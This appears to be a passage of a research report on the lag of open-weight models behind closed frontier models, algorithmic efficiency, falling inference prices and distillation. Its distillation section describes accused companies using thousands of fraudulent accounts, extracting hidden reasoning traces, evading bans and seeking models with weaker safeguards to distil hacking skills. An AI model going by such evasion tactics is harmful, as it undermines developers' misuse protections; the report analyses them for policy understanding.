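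The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the 32-step corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when new. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but they suggest that open models lag further on long tasks than on short ones.

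AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, in tests it did not publish at the time. The lag in hacking therefore seems to have shrunk. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter still. However, it warns against assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jumps in ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the next leading open model, was still well below the newest closed ones.

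Epoch AI has since built a version of its index from hacking tests alone. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on this index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, whose score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. That lag is close to AISI's upper figure. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so its result can't show whether the lag had grown again since July.

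Open models also trailed closed ones by about seven months on a very different skill, when Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

For long tasks in general, the main estimate of the lag is Mozilla's 4.4 months, which comes from its own simplified analysis of METR's time horizons. The estimate deserves little weight, partly because Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, though its report lists areas where closed models lead. More seriously, in Mozilla's analysis, time horizons double faster for open models than for closed ones. If both rates continued, the lag would not stay stable, and open models would overtake closed ones within about a year.

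Other comparisons in Mozilla's report show that the gap varies by task. The open model Kimi K3 debuted at the top of a ranking based on developers' votes on website code. In graded professional work, Claude Fable 5 beat it by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. A holder who needs a model to read large archives should expect a longer lag than the averages.

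### How the counting and the setup change the result

Ihle's threshold method gives longer lags than matching a new open model with its closest closed equivalent. Suppose one closed model scores 20% on a test in July and another scores 30% in November, and no open model passes 20% until one scores 32% the following April. That model is five months behind, but the method also counts the nine-month gap since July, so the average is seven months. For the same reason, Kimi K2.5 has a data point of about ten months in the study, although it was less than ten months behind. Ihle counts this way to make past and present gaps comparable, which is reasonable for studying a trend but makes the results less suitable for estimating how old the equivalent closed model is.

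Luck can also make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so some closed model is likely to cross early by chance. Gaps in testing cause a related problem, because evaluators may never have run the benchmark on the open model that would have crossed first. Ihle had Claude Opus 4.7 reject data points where a missing model would probably have changed the answer, then overruled some of the rejections by hand.

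The results also depend on who runs the open model. Evaluators with secret questions don't want to send them to a Chinese developer, so they often use another company that hosts the same weights and promises not to keep the data. Such hosts sometimes make hard-to-detect mistakes that slightly lower the model's performance, which could explain part of the difference between results on public and private benchmarks. These mistakes probably aren't the main cause, because CAISI avoided such hosts and still found lags of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2.

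A model's score can depend on the prompt. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. On tests where all the leading models score above 90%, a drop that large could move a model several places down the ranking.

All these estimates measure the lag behind the best closed model that the evaluator could test. If developers have better unreleased models, the estimates all understate the lag. CAISI had unusual access when it evaluated GLM-5.2. It compared the model with versions of closed models whose outer safeguards the developers had switched off, so that refusals would not hide the closed models' abilities.

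### Whether the lag is growing

Ihle found a growing lag since January 2025 and AISI found a shrinking one. The *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracker shows the lag peaking at almost 10 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. Ihle's low point came just a month after that peak, when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. One release can halve the measured lag, so any trend drawn through a few years of releases is fragile.

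The mix of tests matters more. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, repeated the calculation separately for 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two in coding, but their lag had grown moderately in most other fields. The average over all 18 benchmarks stayed almost flat at just under five months. An index weighted heavily toward coding will therefore show open models catching up, while one built from abstract puzzles may show them falling behind. The post's full title forecasts a frontier open model for 3 December 2026. On that date, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

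SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* argues that no fixed set of tests can track the lag over several years, because each benchmark is only useful for models from a certain period. The tests that distinguished models in 2023 are now too easy, and the current ones would have been far too hard for the models of that time. The evidence is consistent with a lag that has risen and fallen since 2024 without a lasting trend. For most purposes, four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate, with the upper half of that range more likely for long or unfamiliar work.

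### What the lag means for a preserved copy

By these figures, a preserved copy of a closed frontier model is better than anything freely available for only about four to eight months after the model's release, or perhaps ten for some kinds of work.

A holder who stores the best open-weight model has no such head start. The copy stops being the best open-weight model as soon as a better one is released. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, had lost that position by 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

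The substitute also has to run on the holder's equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by up to a year. A group with one desktop computer may therefore have to wait about a year for a free replacement for today's frontier model.

Open models stay a few months behind the frontier because their developers keep training new ones, partly on the outputs of closed models. A preserved copy doesn't change, so this lag doesn't measure how fast it falls behind. On 1 January 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the best open models and was 7.7 ECI points behind the frontier. By 28 May, someone who had switched to Kimi K2.6 was still 7.7 points behind, while someone who had kept DeepSeek-V3.2 was 12.9 points behind, about five points more than in January.

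A holder can therefore count on a steady lag of four or six months only while the industry keeps releasing open weights. If releases stopped, the best open-weight model would fall further and further behind the frontier, like any other fixed copy. A stored closed model that was better than the open-weight ones when releases stopped would stay better, though it too would continue to fall behind the frontier.

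## Algorithmic efficiency and the falling cost of matching a copy

Developers can often match an older model with much less computation than its first developer used, because training methods have improved. A preserved copy gains nothing from newer methods because its training is finished, but anyone training a new model can use the ones they know about. Reproducing the copy's abilities therefore takes less computation each year.

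### Effective compute

Researchers count the computation behind a model in operations, the single additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. For a standard language model the total is roughly

*K* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

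Two models with the same *K* can differ a great deal in ability, because one developer may have a better architecture or cleaner text. Effective compute takes account of this. It is the physical computation multiplied by an efficiency factor *A*, which equals 1 for the methods of some reference date and rises as methods improve:

effective compute = *K* × *A*.

If this year's methods have a factor of 3 relative to last year's, then 10²⁵ operations now give the ability that 3 × 10²⁵ would have given a year ago. Equivalently, matching last year's model takes a third of the operations. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year, and a model originally took *K*₀ operations, then matching it *t* years later takes

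*K*₀ / *g*^*t*.

Everything depends on *g*, and estimates of it range from about 2 to 60.

### How researchers estimate the factor

The oldest of the main estimates comes from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training text grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*.

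Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and *L*₀ is the part that no model can remove. The other two terms are the errors from having a limited number of weights and a limited amount of text. The researchers then let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow exponentially with a model's publication date. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2017 model with the same *N* and *D*, the researchers attribute the difference to better methods. Computation depends on the product of *N* and *D*, so if each effective value doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

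Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted this law to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year. This figure is now mostly of historical interest, since the data stop at 2023 and cover only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. That range matches the interval found by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, so it probably isn't separate evidence.

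Benchmark scores allow an estimate that includes post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined their ability scale with data on training computation and assumed that

ability = *s* ln *K* + *q*,

where *s* is the gain from more computation and *q* the quality of the methods. To separate the two, they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average slope was 0.168, and among the most capable models *q* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

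That result is very sensitive to the slope, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Following the models with the best methods for their size, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9.

Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. Among the models that gave the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, whose profit margins should be thin because any hosting company can offer them. They then divided out the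 fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about a factor of 3 per year from better algorithms.

This result measures the computation needed to answer questions, not to train a model, so it doesn't confirm the 2.8 from text prediction. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it needs little computation to run but a lot to train for its size.

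### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Better algorithms let developers catch up, by matching an existing model with less computation, and advance the frontier, by getting unprecedented ability from the computation available. The rate of catching up determines how long the preserved copy's ability stays scarce, while frontier progress helps determine how far the leading model gets ahead of the copy.

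Catching up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training computation. Ideally, researchers would measure frontier progress by training a model with the methods of, say, 2020 and today's computing power to see how good it was. Nobody has run that experiment, so they extrapolate from smaller models.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach it so far and fitted a trend. The median annual factor across levels was 16, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement was 57. Results for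 single levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, so neither summary deserves much trust. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Catching up should be faster than frontier progress because latecomers know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how somebody reached it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. But part of the measured speed arises because the first model to reach a level sometimes uses more computation than necessary. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels. About a week later, too soon for the field's methods to have changed much, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated computation.

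One critic argued that Scher's result depended on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had apparently used huge amounts of computation to make up for weaker methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other doubts remain, because newer developers may aim more directly at the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training computation partly by using more at run time. In one of Scher's own comparisons, a small Qwen3 model beat a Qwen2.5 model trained with about ten times as much computation, but it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers.

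The disagreement was smaller than it looked. The critic expected the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, compared with Scher's 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had also tried a direct calculation like Scher's and found a median fall of about 10-fold a year, but they trusted it less than their main result because individual estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. About 10-fold a year seems a sensible working figure for competitors who can learn from newer models, and something closer to 3-fold for those who can't. All these estimates use models from 2025 or earlier, so they leave out the faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026.

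### Gains that depend on scale

Using a single yearly factor means assuming that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various innovations. Most changes made little difference. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their individual results.

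The big exception was the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the main earlier design, grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about 1/29 to reach a higher one. The researchers take training runs of about 10²² operations as typical of notable models in 2023. Extrapolation to that scale suggests that even an early transformer recipe would have needed only 1/350 of the LSTM's computation. A 2022 correction to training practice, which was to increase the training text in step with the number of weights, brought a smaller gain that also grew with scale.

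On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct. The reconstructed gains from 2012 to 2023 total about 3,400-fold, compared with 22,000-fold at the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period may have been as little as 20-fold. The figures for large models are long extrapolations, because the biggest model in the experiments had 29 million weights. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

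If this is right, a group with little computing power gains much less from new methods than the leader does, and a rate measured at the frontier can understate how much compute others need to match an older model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2026 methods might match what the 2025 methods did with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. The smaller figure is more relevant to reproducing the 2025 model. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small when companies compare methods from one year to the next. It could be larger for a copy that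 is five years old.

### What the figures mix together

The popular estimates also combine improvements of very different kinds. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three similar figures agree only by accident: the 8-month halving time, the threefold yearly improvement inferred from prices, and Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks the halving time mostly reflects the growing benefit of the one-off switch to transformers, and that Amodei's guess probably counts some hardware improvements as algorithmic ones. Byrnes accepts the figure from prices but attributes it mainly to companies training small models on the outputs of ever better large ones.

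Apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, Byrnes thinks the core learning methods have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the remaining progress came from better training data. Engineers also get more out of particular chips, but these gains are limited because a chip's utilization cannot exceed 100%. Some of the most important changes, such as training models to reason at length, can't really be measured as efficiency gains.

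Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, engineering 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, so efficiency slightly less than doubled each year. Byrnes has never trained a language model and offers the split only as a plausible guess. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the scaling experiments suggest that progress at that size would be slower than at the frontier.

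How easily someone can reproduce a copy's ability depends on the mixture, because some ingredients are harder to get than others. Anybody can use a published architecture, but expensive private data stays with the company that paid for it, and training on a newer model's outputs requires access to that model. Better serving software is unusual because it can help the copy's holder directly, by running the old weights faster on the same chips.

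### Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations

The table shows, for three rates of algorithmic progress, how many operations another developer would need to match a preserved model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
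| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²² | 7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. After two years of efficiency gains at the slowest rate, matching the copy would take about three times that much compute, which only well-funded companies and governments could manage. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would take about a quarter as much compute as V3.2-Exp. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, it would take less than a hundredth as much, which might put it within reach of a university.

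The cost in money falls faster because chips improve too. Byrnes cites a 30% yearly increase in operations per dollar. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, reproducing the copy becomes about 15 times cheaper after two years, compared with 9 times from algorithms alone. But the table covers only the final training run, and leaves out failed experiments, staff, data, and the computation used for any stronger model that supplied training examples. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled for this last reason.

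### More rivals and a stronger leader

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model to a given level of ability. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level with the resources it already has. Large developers benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead even as more actors match the abilities of their older models.

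The access effect makes the copy less scarce, and market data give some idea of how quickly scarcity value disappears. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, even though the weights stayed the same and prices rarely changed. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

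Buyers on OpenRouter switch more readily than most, so these rates are probably near the fast end. The market also grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. The median frontier version still on sale a year later was earning only about 8% less in absolute terms, so its customers evidently still found it useful. The loss of share also varied by task: a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming but did not fall at all in translation.

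Cheaper training doesn't help the holder catch the leader because of the performance effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows about 5-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two. Over the same two years, a group with a fixed supply of chips would gain only 9-fold by training a new model from scratch with the latest methods.

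Results from Ho, Denain and colleagues give a rough estimate of the effect on ability. They found that the frontier rose 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would raise a model with fixed training computation by about 0.3 units a year. These rates are equivalent to about 13 and 7 ECI points a year. A group that kept retraining with constant computing power would therefore fall about 6 points further behind each year, while an unchanged copy would fall about 13 points further behind. Estimates for the effect of better methods range from about 2 to 12 points a year, but even at the top of that range the group wouldn't quite keep up. It would also have to know the leader's methods.

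### The price of running a model

Newer models can also match the copy's ability for less money. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that price has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

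The price of matching an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that prices fall 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. This helps explain why earlier estimates varied so much. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Someone who has just stored a frontier model should therefore expect the price of equivalent work to fall fastest early on.

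Broader price indices show a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated that prices per token, adjusted for the models' ability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. They did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman followed only the cheapest model that reached each score. A copy's scarcity depends more on the cheapest substitute than on the average price, because one good substitute is enough. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price of a completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data. The 13-fold figure is still best read as describing the price of a benchmark score, because real work also involves failed attempts and checking, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

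The holder's running costs do not fall with these prices. The copy needs the same computation for each answer as before, so only better chips and serving software make it cheaper to run. At the 3-fold yearly rate that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attribute to algorithms, a newer model of equal ability could do about three times as much work on the holder's chips after one year, and nine times as much after two. In a contest that depends on running many copies at once, this difference could matter as much as the gap in ability.

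The leader can use the same savings. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this point about competition from open models in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), arguing that frontier companies release smarter models and also offer each lower level of capability more cheaply. A regime with the best laboratories would therefore have a stronger model for hard problems and a cheap one, as good as the copy, for everything else.

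### Frontier ability on ordinary hardware

Once a small enough model matches the copy, people no longer need a data centre to have that ability. The latest estimate of how long this takes is from Epoch AI, which found in 2025 that models on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by up to a year.

The desktop model may not be a full replacement. If developers of small models train heavily for the usual benchmarks, the true lag is longer than benchmark scores suggest. A small model that writes much longer answers can also be slow on a single graphics card.

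## Distillation and its need for a living teacher

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of a stronger model called the teacher. The American and Chinese governments argued over the method in 2026 because it helps companies with few chips keep up with richer rivals. It could also be the cheapest way for the holder of a preserved copy to keep up, but only while the holder can query a newer model.

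### How one model learns from another

The simplest form uses the teacher's written answers. A developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. If the teacher answered prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher wrote. This takes only prompts and access to the teacher. Good prompts are often the hardest part to get, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

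A developer can also train the student model on the teacher's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate, while the trace contains every step. However, most makers of closed models hide the traces.

The original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that most of what people now call distillation is really training on synthetic data. In the stricter version, the teacher gives a probability *p*(*v*) to every possible next token *v*, and training reduces

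Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)],

which is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 20%, a written answer reveals only the word it picked, but the probabilities reveal both. The developer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that returns the probabilities. Both models should also cut text into the same tokens. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes ways of translating between different sets of tokens, but calls the restriction a serious one.

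A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts or give probabilities for each token in them, so that training corrects the mistakes the student makes. This requires a working teacher throughout training, whereas a developer can store a teacher's written answers and use them years later.

### What the student gains

Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well a student predicts text when it learns from a teacher's probabilities. The student's loss depends on four quantities,

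*L*ₛ ≈ *L*ₛ(*N*ₛ, *D*ₛ, *N*ₜ, *D*ₜ),

the number of weights in the student and the teacher and the number of tokens each trained on. If a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, ordinary training usually works better.

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse because the student could no longer model the teacher's probabilities well, an effect Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. Lambert similarly reports that open projects with published training recipes have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

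Early attempts to train student models on a teacher's written answers worked poorly. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters liked the students' answers, but the students had copied ChatGPT's confident style and gained little factual knowledge or problem-solving skill.

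Two years later DeepSeek got much more out of the method. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples (some 4 billion tokens) prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The base models were better than those of 2023, there was far more data, and the examples included R1's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA-Diamond. R1 has many more weights than its students but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

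| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but very little on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses these students to estimate how much computation distillation saves. The students needed several times less pretraining computation than ordinary models with the same scores on GPQA-Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH.

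Savings across a broad range of abilities are probably smaller. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's distilled "mini" models come close to the full versions in some comparisons, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can make training several times more efficient.

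### The accusations of 2026

Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gave the first detailed figures in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the company does not sell in China.

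All three companies targeted Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions and grade answers against a marking scheme, which can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Moonshot wanted training data for computer vision and operating a computer. MiniMax was the heaviest user. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

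Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes new campaigns by seven Chinese companies that Anthropic had identified by September. The table shows Anthropic's counts. It gave no new number for MiniMax and none for SenseTime, which had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

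| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

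The rows cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. The counts come from a competitor of the accused companies, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

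The US government has largely backed the companies. A White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", Lawfare reported. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled anything for K3, The Next Web reported. But on 30 September OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

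The claim about Fable is the weakest of these. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Z.ai.

The accused companies have said little publicly. None of the three had responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not replied to Chen and Zhang (2026) when China's state-run Global Times published their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled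 American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries.

### How developers try to prevent distillation

Developers try to make outputs less useful for distillation and access harder to get. Anthropic shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace. It also runs classifiers to detect extraction attempts, tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can ban them together, and can require proof of identity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications.

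These measures mostly slow distillation rather than stop it. Moonshot and DeepSeek both found ways to recover full reasoning traces despite the summaries. Another company tried more than 12,000 different requests for the hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

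Z.ai gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Fable 5 and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Stronger safeguards protected Fable 5, but Z.ai could still get the same skill from the other models. A single developer's safeguards therefore achieve little while rivals offer similar models with less protection.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that anything short of withdrawing a model from nearly everyone would stop distillation. A grey market supplies Chinese students, programmers and companies with American models, and distillers are only some of its customers. Export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models probably prevented distillation for a time, but only because almost nobody could use them. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos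 Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

In a joint advisory, American security agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. But the number of exchanges shows only how much the companies wanted the data, and is a poor measure of how much the data improved their models. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, accepts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that benchmark scores alone can't separate a company's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

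In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers how a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power could compete. It could invent better methods, copy the rival's methods, or train on the rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Inventing methods gives the poorer company no special advantage, since the richer one can afford more experiments and higher salaries. The richer company can also copy the poorer one, especially if the poorer one publishes its weights. Only distillation clearly favours the company that is behind. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the tenfold gap "several times" without closing it.

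A rough calculation converts that guess into months. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a company needs by a factor of 3. If the company's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, like the leader's, making up for the loss of distillation takes ln 3/ln 15 of a year, or about five months. For a factor of 5, it takes about seven months. A company that lost its teachers but otherwise grew as fast as the leaders would therefore fall another five to seven months behind, and the average lag would rise from four months to between nine and eleven.

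Lambert would expect a smaller effect. In Lambert's account, companies use a stronger model's outputs mainly to start the student off in a new field, with roughly a million prompts. They then do rounds of filtering, add more data and run extensive reinforcement learning, and these later steps account for more of the final performance than they used to. Using a model as expensive as Fable 5 as a teacher during reinforcement learning would cost too much and add little.

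Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes a similar case from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models. American companies pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Beren describes as distilling from humans. Chinese companies could do the same, but distil from models mostly because it is cheaper and less trouble. Beren's best evidence is that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to train one version of R1 to reason, with no examples from a teacher. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly.

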